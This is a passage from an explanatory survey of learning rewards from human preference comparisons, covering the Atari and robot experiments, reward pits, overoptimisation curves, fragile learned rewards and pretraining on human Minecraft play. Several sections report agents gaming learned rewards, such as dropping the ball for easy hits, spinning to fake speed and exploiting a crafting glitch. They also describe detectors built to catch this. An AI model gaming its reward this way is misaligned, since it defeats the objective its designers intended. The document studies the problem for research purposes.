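Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of agent, using an algorithm called A3C, with three sources of reward: 5,500 human labels, synthetic labels, and the score itself. Because the synthetic labels contain no human error, they can be used to measure how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons instead of directly from the score.

| Game | Synthetic labels compared with training on the score | Approximate score with 3,300 and 5,500 synthetic labels |
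|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal or close | 10,000 and 10,000 |
| Pong | Equal or close | 20 and 20 |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower | 800 and 1,200 |
| Q*bert | Close in the end, but slower | 5,000 and 13,000 |
| Breakout | Never equal | 20 and 20 |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, though it often passed the first level | Not listed |
| Enduro | Little learning from either | 0 and 0 |

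In most of the games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested three causes for the shortfall: mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and contractors working in bursts, which concentrated the labels in a few stages of training.

Q*bert and Enduro were the exceptions. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Short clips of the game can be confusing to judge. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat A3C, the agent trained on the score. The game rewards overtaking, which an agent driving at random almost never manages, so A3C had little to learn from. The labellers favoured any progress towards passing a car, which amounted to reward shaping without anyone writing the intermediate rewards.

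The Enduro result shows less than it first appears to. The agent trained on human labels did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, trained on the score. A later experiment with DQN reached about 1,600 points from synthetic labels alone, so the zeros in the table are due more to how A3C explores than to any weakness of synthetic labels. The human results also come from only one run per game, while the other results come from three.

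On simulated robots, training with 700 labels nearly matched training with the coded reward, and training with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues think the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also gives positive values to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. For a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. The labellers had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this worked better than the coded reward's bonus for standing.

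Longer clips improved the reward model more per label but less per second of video. Labellers needed a moment to understand the situation however short the clip was, so very short clips wasted their time. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

### Goals with no score

The researchers gave the labels themselves for the backflip and for driving level with other cars in the game Enduro. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 labels.

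According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, whereas the 900 labels took under an hour. The robot trained on the handwritten reward did flip, but the researchers, who were judging their own method, found it much less elegant than the robot trained on comparisons.

The driving task reversed the aim of Enduro by asking labellers to favour clips in which the agent neither overtook other cars nor was overtaken. After about 1,300 labels and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for much of the episode, although changes in the background scenery confused it. The new behaviour required a change to the labellers' rule for choosing between clips, but not to the program.

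### Adding demonstrations

An untrained agent may never do anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never earns a point, so a labeller sees only equally useless clips. To address this, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, started from recordings of a professional game tester playing three to nine episodes of each of nine games.

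The agent first imitated the tester. It then went through the same loop of clips, labels and refitting, with up to 6,800 labels over 50 million steps. It learned using a version of DQN, which estimates the expected return of each action. An extra training term kept the estimate for the tester's action above the others by a fixed margin. This term and the recordings in the agent's memory were kept throughout training, so the demonstrations continued to influence the agent after the imitation phase.

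Ibarz and colleagues also made labels from the recordings by pairing each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip of the tester and marking the tester's as better. This added 1,000 labels without asking anyone to compare clips. They dropped the ensemble because choosing pairs by its members' disagreement slowed training and did no better than choosing at random.

The scores below are approximate, and all the labels used are synthetic. The last column shows scores for the same algorithm with the same demonstrations, but trained on the true score.

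| Game | Tester's average | 6,800 labels, no demonstrations | Demonstrations, 6,800 labels and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | Did not improve with more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
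| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

According to the paper's summary, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, but according to its detailed results, it did so in every game except Private Eye. The paper counts the agent's performance in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but the tester had played both games poorly, and in Enduro the agent did better without the demonstrations.

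Demonstrations helped most in the three games chosen because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, they took the agent from no progress to about 3,000 points. That is close to what an agent trained on the true score achieved with the same demonstrations, but less than a tenth of the tester's average. In Hero, extra labels helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. In Private Eye, an agent with demonstrations and ordinary labels did worse than one that only imitated the demonstrations. With demonstrations and the automatic labels, the agent reached 52,000 points, more than the agent trained on the true score. In the games that depended on demonstrations, a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, already improved the results significantly.

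A comparison records which of two clips is better, but not by how much. This is a limitation in Seaquest, a submarine game in which rescuing a full load of divers and bringing them to the surface earns far more than shooting a fish. Compared with a clip worth 10 points, a clip worth 11 and a clip worth 100 get the same result. The reward model can learn the size of a gap only from clips that happen to fall in between. The agent also never learned to come up for air. Because the episode didn't end, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent more than made up for it with the extra time spent shooting.

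### Human labels against synthetic labels

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the training with human labellers, using the demonstrations but not the automatic labels. Human labels gave better results than synthetic labels only in Beamrider. They gave similar results in most other games and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Labelling mistakes explain part of the gap, as the labellers got 5% to 10% of the pairs wrong. When the researchers added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance barely fell in most games. It fell more in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that a few wrong labels can outweigh the right ones.

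The other cause was that people rewarded something different from the score. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to collect an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not punish, and the agent became passive. Nobody wanted the agent to drop the ball or stand still, so the problem was not simply that the score failed to measure what people wanted. The labellers seem to have judged each moment as a step towards good play, a habit that had helped in Enduro, and the agent then maximised the total reward from those moments.

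More recent studies with people, mostly on simulated robots and cars, support the view that human labels differ from a score in ways that are not just noise. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots while seeing each clip's total reward on the screen. For some kinds of pair, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated whole runs instead of comparing them. They often gave different ratings to runs with similar total rewards, but agents trained on their ratings did nearly as well as agents trained on simulated ratings.

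People's beliefs about the agent also affect their answers. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), 259 participants chose between videos of a simulated self-driving car after instructions meant to change what some of them believed about its abilities. The preferences changed significantly. A labeller who thinks the car can handle a difficult manoeuvre may prefer a clip that sets one up, whereas a program that reads only the score is unaffected by such beliefs.

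The assumption that 10% of answers are random has been reasonably accurate. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work made errors in 12.8% of preferences when they compared clips in pairs and 10.8% when they compared groups of clips. The sample was too small to show that comparing groups is better.

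### What has changed since

The results in the two Atari papers no longer reflect what agents can do, but the papers' core procedure is still the default. *PrefO2O* (2026) sums a model's rewards over each clip, puts the sums into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the cross-entropy. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the 2017 procedure, including its ensemble of three reward models. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed the assumptions around the procedure.

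One assumption behind the formula is that people compare the clips' total rewards. In a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, the agent might walk towards the exit in one clip and away from it in another, without reaching it in either. Both totals are zero, so the formula predicts an even split, but almost anyone would choose the first clip. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) adds to each clip's total an estimate of how well the agent will do from the clip's last step onwards. The regret model instead assumes that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. Assmus and colleagues object that a labeller may not know what the best action is.

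A wrong assumption about how people judge may do less harm than it seems to. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, explain that when people judge by regret but a program fits summed rewards to their answers, the network learns roughly how good each action is compared with the best alternative. An agent that maximises this still ends up with the best policy. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead addresses the mismatch by influencing labellers to judge as the formula assumes.

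Another difficulty is that the reward model learns from whole clips, while the policy uses its output one step at a time. A clip's total reward of 2 could come from one step worth 2 or from 25 steps worth 0.08 each. Both fit the label, but they train the policy differently. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch badly damages learning, and update the policy on whole segments instead. Their method did better than earlier methods on simulated robots.

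Some methods don't use a reward model. Assmus and colleagues collect several judgements of each pair and use the formula in reverse to estimate the difference in value from how often each clip is preferred. If clip A is preferred 73% of the time, its estimated value is about 1 higher than B's, and the algorithm makes the actions in A more likely in proportion to that difference. This avoids errors from a reward model but requires repeated judgements of the same pair. The estimate is worse when clips are too short or too long. The method did best in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, but the three methods it was compared with also work without a reward model, so the tests don't show whether leaving it out is an advantage.

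Methods for choosing which pairs to ask people about have improved more clearly. The 2017 ensemble method selected pairs on which its models disagreed, but resolving some disagreements does not change what a good agent does. For example, the models may disagree about which of two actions is worse when both lead to a dead end. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects pairs on which the models disagree about long-term value. With only ten labels, this raised the score from 18 to 79 on a simulated task in which a robot arm sweeps an object.

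They also tested the method on Atari with fifteen people, each of whom made 50 comparisons per game. The agent scored about 13,500 in Q*bert, where the 2017 agent, trained with 5,500 human labels, had failed to pass the first level. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newer agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play and does not have to explore. An earlier method that also learns from recordings, but chooses which pairs to compare by disagreement about reward, scored about 7,900.

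Other methods use different criteria to choose which pairs people compare. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) selects the pair whose answer should be most informative about the reward model's parameters. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs whose movements are easy to tell apart, because people can struggle to compare a pair that is informative in theory.

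To learn more from each comparison, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask for a reason along with the choice. In one version, μ is 1 if the person rejected a clip because it was unsafe and 0.75 if they simply liked the other one better. The loss for μ = 0.75 is smallest when the clips' total rewards differ by 1.1, whereas μ = 1 keeps pushing them apart, so the agent learns to treat unsafe behaviour as worse than behaviour the person merely liked less. They tested this in a car-racing game. The user first drove for a few minutes inside a simulator learned from recordings, then compared clips of that driving in a single round, so the agent did not have to crash in the real game to learn that crashing is bad. Giving reasons made the agent safer but sometimes reduced its performance.

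*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. The two that used groups generally worked best. But a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, and people might find it much harder to score a group of situations accurately than to choose between two clips.

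Finally, the 2017 formula treats all labels as if they came from one person. Lin and Brown trained a single reward model on labels from users with different aims, where the largest group supplied ten times as many labels as the others. The model learned the safety rules everyone shared, but it also over-rewarded the behaviour the largest group liked. They prove that once one group's share of the labels passes a threshold, the model ranks behaviour exactly as that group does.

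## How do learned reward models go wrong?

An agent trained on a reward model can play badly for several reasons. Ibarz and colleagues separated four in their Atari experiments:

- the reward model fits the labels badly
- the agent fails to maximise the reward that the model outputs
- the labellers make mistakes
- the labellers judge play by something other than the score

During training, the policy also reaches situations that no label covered, where the reward model's output is little better than a guess.

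### Finding the cause of a low score

Synthetic labels rule out both human causes, so if an agent does badly with them, the cause is the reward model's fit or the agent itself.

Ibarz and colleagues checked the reward model's fit by comparing its loss with the lowest loss that any model could reach. Ties keep that minimum above zero, because even the best prediction for a tied pair, 50%, gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If 60% of pairs are ties, the average loss cannot fall below 0.42. In Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to the minimum. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest it was 50% to 100% higher, and in Enduro it was more than four times the minimum. The Enduro agent still played well. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the program marks one of them as better. The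 reward model missed many of these fine distinctions but learned to recognise crashes, which lose far more points.

With synthetic labels, the model's total reward and the true score over the same stretches of play agreed reasonably well in most games, so a bad fit was not the main problem. With human labels, the Q\*bert model's reward did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two within 25 steps, though this hardly mattered over 1,000 steps.

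When a game has a score, researchers can easily check whether the agent is at fault by training the same agent directly on the score. A3C learned little in Enduro even with the score, so the problem was exploration. When there is no score, researchers can compare the total reward the model gives the trained agent with the total it gives a good demonstration. If the demonstration gets more, the agent has failed to maximise the learned reward. If the agent gets more despite playing worse, the reward model is wrong.

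The people giving feedback sometimes made mistakes, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge, and sometimes judged by something other than the score, which caused trouble in more games.

### Reward pits

In games that are hard to explore, Ibarz and colleagues found that human feedback created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. This happened when annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The researchers had thought human labels might have an advantage in these games, because a person can reward a promising move long before it earns any points.

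A learned reward model can trap an agent in one place. Suppose labellers of a platform game prefer clips in which the character is near a ladder that leads to new rooms, and the reward model comes to output 0.05 for each step spent there. No clip has shown the rooms above, and the model outputs about zero for them. A thousand steps beside the ladder then earn 50, while a thousand steps exploring beyond it earn about zero. Each label was sensible, since being near the ladder is better than being far from it. But the labellers meant to reward the progress of reaching the ladder once, and the agent keeps collecting the reward for as long as it stands there.

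Potential-based shaping prevents this in coded rewards, but nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula imposes the same restriction on a learned reward.

Ibarz and colleagues did not report how often pits occurred. Human shaping helped in Enduro, perhaps because the agent passes one car after another and has nowhere to get stuck.

### Situations the labels never covered

A reward model can be accurate on the clips that people compared and wrong elsewhere. When the situations a model is used in differ from those it was trained on, the difference is called distribution shift. Reinforcement learning makes the shift worse because it searches for high rewards, including mistaken ones. Suppose a model scores 999 out of 1,000 behaviours correctly and gives the other one 10 points too many. Its average error is only 0.01 points, but an agent that maximises reward may well choose that behaviour.

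In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels were synthetic, so human error cannot explain the result. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. That is plausible for Pong, since an untrained player loses most points and clips of its play show few points won.

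Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. As training continued in these three games, the predicted reward rose while the score collapsed. The published curves show one run per game.

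A reward model fitted to whole clips can put the reward at the wrong moment. For example, if it rewards approaching a treasure instead of picking it up, an agent could earn reward repeatedly by approaching, backing off and approaching again.

### Training a new agent on an old reward model

The original agents had done well with the same reward models that misled the new ones. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied this difference, which Ibarz and colleagues had covered in half a page. It called the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent trained on the finished model a relearner.

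In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, researchers collected 2,000 synthetic comparisons per run and varied how much the sampler, the agent whose clips were labelled, practised between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. More practice improved the samplers but worsened the relearners, new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward model. With 8 million steps, most labelled clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. The researchers suggest that a model fitted mostly to good running gives poor guidance to a beginner, which needs to know whether shuffling forward is better than flailing on the spot. The effect did not recur in a simple ten-by-ten grid, so it may depend on the task.

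A second experiment showed these false rewards in a 20-by-20 grid of two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers soon stayed there, so few labels covered the outer room. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The network had assigned high rewards to places in the outer room, though nothing in the data supported them. When the reward was the average of five networks' outputs, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because separately trained networks tend to make different errors in unlabelled places. If the errors were independent, averaging five networks would reduce the typical error by a factor of √5, to about 45% of a single network's.

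It is debatable whether a relearning failure matters if the original agent plays well, since a user can keep that agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method has learned a policy, not a reward function. This matters when comparing learned rewards with coded ones, because a team can reuse a coded reward for a new algorithm or a larger network, although it may need tuning. A learned reward that works only for its original agent needs new labels each time. McKinney and colleagues' own tasks were simple, and they leave open whether the failures in Atari have the same cause.

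### High accuracy on the wrong features

A reward model can accurately predict labels held back from training, which is the obvious way to check it, and still produce an agent that performs badly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons in three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch.

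| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the reward model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents had maximised their training reward. In the reaching task, the reward model gave the failed policy an average total reward of 45 and the good policy 3.4.

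In the feeding task, the model had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth counts as +10, and one 10 cm behind it counts as −10. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, where the two measures shrink together. An agent that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin, because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in that data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of fault reward confusion.

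Higher accuracy also did not guarantee a better agent. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. In the scratching task, neither more labels nor a larger network helped, but performance rose sharply when the researchers gave the model an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. In the feeding task, agents trained with a reward model that could not observe the food succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% for a model that could. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

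These were robot tasks with programmed labels, and nobody has run the same tests on Atari reward models. But an Atari model receives the whole screen, which contains far more irrelevant detail. Changes of scenery also disrupted the Enduro agent that had learned to keep level with other cars.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward rises and then falls as a language model trains on a learned reward. They needed more labels than people could cheaply supply, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained a language model on the smaller models' rewards, and graded the results with the gold model.

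The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With d as its square root, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β the later decline. By this formula, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. More labels gave higher gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. That threshold does not carry over to other settings, since 700 labels were enough for the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues.

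Random error alone would not produce the decline, which requires some other kind of error, such as one that grows in situations unlike the model's training data. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high learned reward would partly select for noise, but the true reward would still rise. With a variance of 3 in the true reward and 1 in the noise, the true reward would rise by an average of 0.75 points for each extra point of learned reward.

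Nobody appears to have fitted this curve to a game-playing agent. Predicted reward and score also diverged with the frozen models in Atari, but the researchers plotted them against training time rather than distance from the starting policy. That distance is an awkward measure for an agent that starts with random play, because every competent policy is far from random. The nearest equivalent is *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which tracks the true reward in gridworlds and other small environments as policies optimise a flawed reward harder. It includes a rule for stopping training early. The rule is pessimistic, so it can stop well before the best point, but it helps more when the flawed reward would have done more damage.

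Later work on language models added the number of labels to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Allowing a larger K than log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Labels also bring sharply diminishing returns: under the paper's upper bound, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 40% at most. The law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. Its derivation treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so a label reveals nothing about responses that nobody compared. A game reward model relies on similar screens deserving similar rewards, so the numbers may differ there.

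### Staying close to labelled behaviour

A reward model fitted only once can work. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* reports an agent in the console game Bleeding Edge that learned to run consistently to one chosen launch pad out of three, using a reward model trained on a single batch of synthetic labels. But the policy could not drift far from the labelled behaviour, because the labelled runs came from the same pretrained agent, the task took about ten seconds, and training changed only the last layer of the agent's network.

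The Playhouse agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had a much wider range of tasks. Its modelled reward rose throughout training on both training and held-out episodes, and it succeeded at placing one object next to another about twice as often as with imitation alone. The agent continued to imitate people while it trained on the reward. The researchers also swapped in the wrong instruction or reply in about a third of the episodes, which gave the reward model artificial examples of bad behaviour that the recordings might lack.

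A KL term is a more direct way to limit how far the policy moves, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. When Tien and colleagues added a divergence penalty, performance got even worse, because the agent also exploited the network that estimated the penalty.

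### Does continuing feedback repair the loopholes?

Ibarz and colleagues argue that loopholes are a problem mainly for reward models that are no longer updated. If people keep labelling, an exploit soon appears in the clips, the labellers mark it as bad, and the next version of the model stops rewarding it. The Atari results support this. With continuing labels, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but the drops were temporary. Reward hacking persisted only when the researchers froze the feedback.

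The remedy depends on someone noticing the exploit. Most of these experiments used synthetic labels, which a program generates from the score, so they don't depend on how the clips look. A human annotator compares two short clips and can notice an exploit only if it appears in one of them. The labelling schedule provides about 50 pairs per 100,000 steps early in training and five at the end. If an exploit takes up 1% of late play, a random pair has about a 2% chance of showing it, so it would appear roughly once in a million steps. The human annotators also labelled in batches about six hours apart, and the agent played about 1.2 million steps between batches.

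Continuing feedback cannot correct a reward model's error if the labellers make the same error. The people who rewarded hitting the ball in Pong kept labelling throughout training, and more labels from them would only have reinforced the agent's bad habit.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of labelling on a language model, with a larger reward model providing the labels instead of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Fitting the reward model to all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was reliable, whereas policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Atari agents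 also continue from their previous policy, so frequent updates may partly explain their recoveries.

Another language model can also watch for exploits of the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to periodically read the policy's output and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. Training on the reward model alone eventually lowered results on outside tests of counselling and creative writing, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the habits already found, which suggests that labelling an exploit does not always remove it. The method has not yet been shown to spot exploits in video of a game.

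### Detection and repair compared with coded rewards

Agents exploit both hand-coded and learned rewards, but the cause is harder to find in a learned reward. A programmer can trace the healing exploit in Pokémon Red to one term of the reward formula, while a reward model has no readable formula to check. Tien and colleagues measured how their reward model's output changed with each input and could see that it rewarded speed, because the inputs were named quantities such as velocity and torque. The same analysis of an Atari reward model would identify pixels, which are harder to interpret.

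An observer who knows what good play looks like can spot reward hacking by watching the agent, whether the reward is learned or hand-coded. Automated monitoring often needs more information. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them on episodes from Atari, simulated robots and gridworlds. Measured against experts' judgements, 78% of the episodes the detectors flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and the detectors caught 82% of all cases. Some of the detectors compare the training reward with the true objective, so someone must already be able to compute that objective.

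Fixing a hand-coded reward takes programming skill and often several rounds of trial and error, but the programmer knows exactly which rule has changed. Anyone who can recognise bad play can help fix a learned reward, but retraining the network may also change its output in situations nobody has checked.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) combines coded and learned rewards by learning a correction to add to the coded reward. The correction is learned from preferences between the play of an agent trained on the current reward and that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. In the invented boat race, where circling a buoy earns more than finishing, a person would prefer the boat that finishes. Raising the reward for finishing or lowering the reward for circling would both fit that preference.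 The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most hacked rewards are too high somewhere, and it mostly leaves the coded reward unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences. On reward-hacking tasks from Pan and colleagues, it needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The preferences were synthetic, so the test does not show whether people would spot the exploits.

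Combining a learned reward with a game's own reward can also create a new fault. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that trained on a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences. With that reward alone, the agent concentrated on survival, much as a human player would. In one task, when the game's reward was added, the agent behaved in ways that went against human intuition, a problem the researchers named "misalignment by composition".

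## What does pretraining on human play contribute?

An agent can't learn from a reward it never earns, even if the reward has no loopholes. To get a log in Minecraft, a player has to hit a tree for three seconds, which takes sixty attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks with probability one half at each step would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or about a billion billion. The log is only the first of about a dozen items needed to get a diamond. Pretraining on recordings of human play trains the agent to imitate people who already know the sequence, so it earns some reward early and can learn from it.

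### How VPT learned from unlabelled video

Behavioural cloning needs recordings that pair what the player saw with what the player did, but online videos show only the screen. Baker and colleagues inferred the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes a stretch of video and outputs the key presses and mouse movements that probably produced it.

Inferring an action after it happens is much easier than predicting it. If the inventory screen opens in the next frame, the player almost certainly pressed the inventory key, even if nothing in the earlier frames hinted at it. The inverse dynamics model receives frames from before and after each action, whereas a policy receives only past frames and must also guess what the player is trying to do. On the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy.

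The method has four steps:

1. Contractors play Minecraft while software records their keys and mouse. After training on 1,962 hours of this, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right on new recordings, and its mouse predictions explained 97% of the variation.
2. A web search finds about 270,000 hours of video. A classifier removes segments from other game modes and segments with a logo or the player's face on the screen, which leaves about 70,000 hours.
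3. The inverse dynamics model labels every frame with an action.
4. A policy with half a billion parameters learns to predict those actions from past frames alone.

People press nothing in 35% of frames, but early clones often pressed nothing in more than 95%. Deleting idle frames from the data fixed this.

The finished clone cut down trees, made planks, swam and hunted animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also had no input for a goal, so it could not be told to make a table. Baker and colleagues then trained the clone further on narrower data. Videos about starting a new world raised the number of tables by a factor of 2.5 but added no new skills. Recordings of contractors building a house raised it by a factor of 213, and the clone began to make wooden and stone tools.

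### The same reward from different starting points

The next stage was reinforcement learning in ten-minute episodes, with hand-coded rewards for fifteen items, from logs to a diamond pickaxe. The main comparison was between four agents.

| Starting policy | KL term | Average return | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Cloned on 70,000 hours | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
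| Cloned again on early-game video | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Cloned again on early-game video | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The items that need no smelted iron are worth 16 points in total, so a return of 13 means the agent collected most of them. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Contractors with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%, though they made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

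Pretraining caused the gap between the agent that earned 25 points and another that earned almost none, since all four agents trained on the same reward. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to luck.

The rise from 13 to 25 is more surprising, because the early-game videos were already among the 70,000 hours. The second round of cloning only put more weight on the opening minutes of the game. Without this round, the agent never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think the first clone was so unlikely to smelt anything, even when it had the materials, that reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce.

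A more skilled clone was not always a better starting point. In preliminary runs with slightly different settings, the house-building clone, which could already make stone tools, led at first. The early-game clone overtook it after about 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron.

Pretraining on human play also helps when the reward is deceptive, as when the fastest way to get cobblestone is to leave the crafting table behind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that people generally plan further ahead and keep such tools, so a policy that starts by imitating them is less likely to abandon the table. But pretraining does not close loopholes in the reward. The same work describes a glitch that let the agent collect the reward for a crafting table without spending the materials or producing a usable table.

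### How the KL term preserves unused skills

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that makes the agent better at chopping trees also changes what it would do at a furnace. Until the agent has iron ore, it can't earn a reward for smelting that would correct this change. By the time it gets some ore, it may have lost the habit of smelting, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

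To prevent it, Baker and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, π₀, and added a penalty to the training loss of the new policy, π:

penalty = ρ × KL(π₀, π)

KL(π₀, π) = Σₐ π₀(a) log [π₀(a) / π(a)]

The sum runs over all the actions a available in a situation, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent is at a furnace with ore, and the frozen policy gives a 5% chance to the action that starts smelting and 95% to all other actions. If the new policy also gives smelting 5%, the KL divergence is zero. If the chance falls to 0.05%, the divergence is 0.18, and at 0.0005% it is 0.41. The divergence grows without limit as the chance approaches zero, so the new policy incurs a large penalty for dropping any action that people sometimes take.

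Where the reward favours no action over another, the policy is mainly influenced by the KL term, which pulls it back towards what players did. Reinforcement learning often uses an entropy bonus instead, which encourages the agent to try all actions equally. That works in a small game, but in Minecraft random key presses almost never lead anywhere new.

The right value of ρ was hard to find because a high value stopped the agent from pursuing the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills. The researchers started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 training iterations, which reduced it to about 0.03. This left the agent free to depart from human play later in training, after it had a chance to learn which skills earn reward.

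Without the KL term, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent never learned to make any items beyond the four its starting policy could already make. On these figures, pretraining helped little unless the KL term kept the policy close to human play during reinforcement learning.

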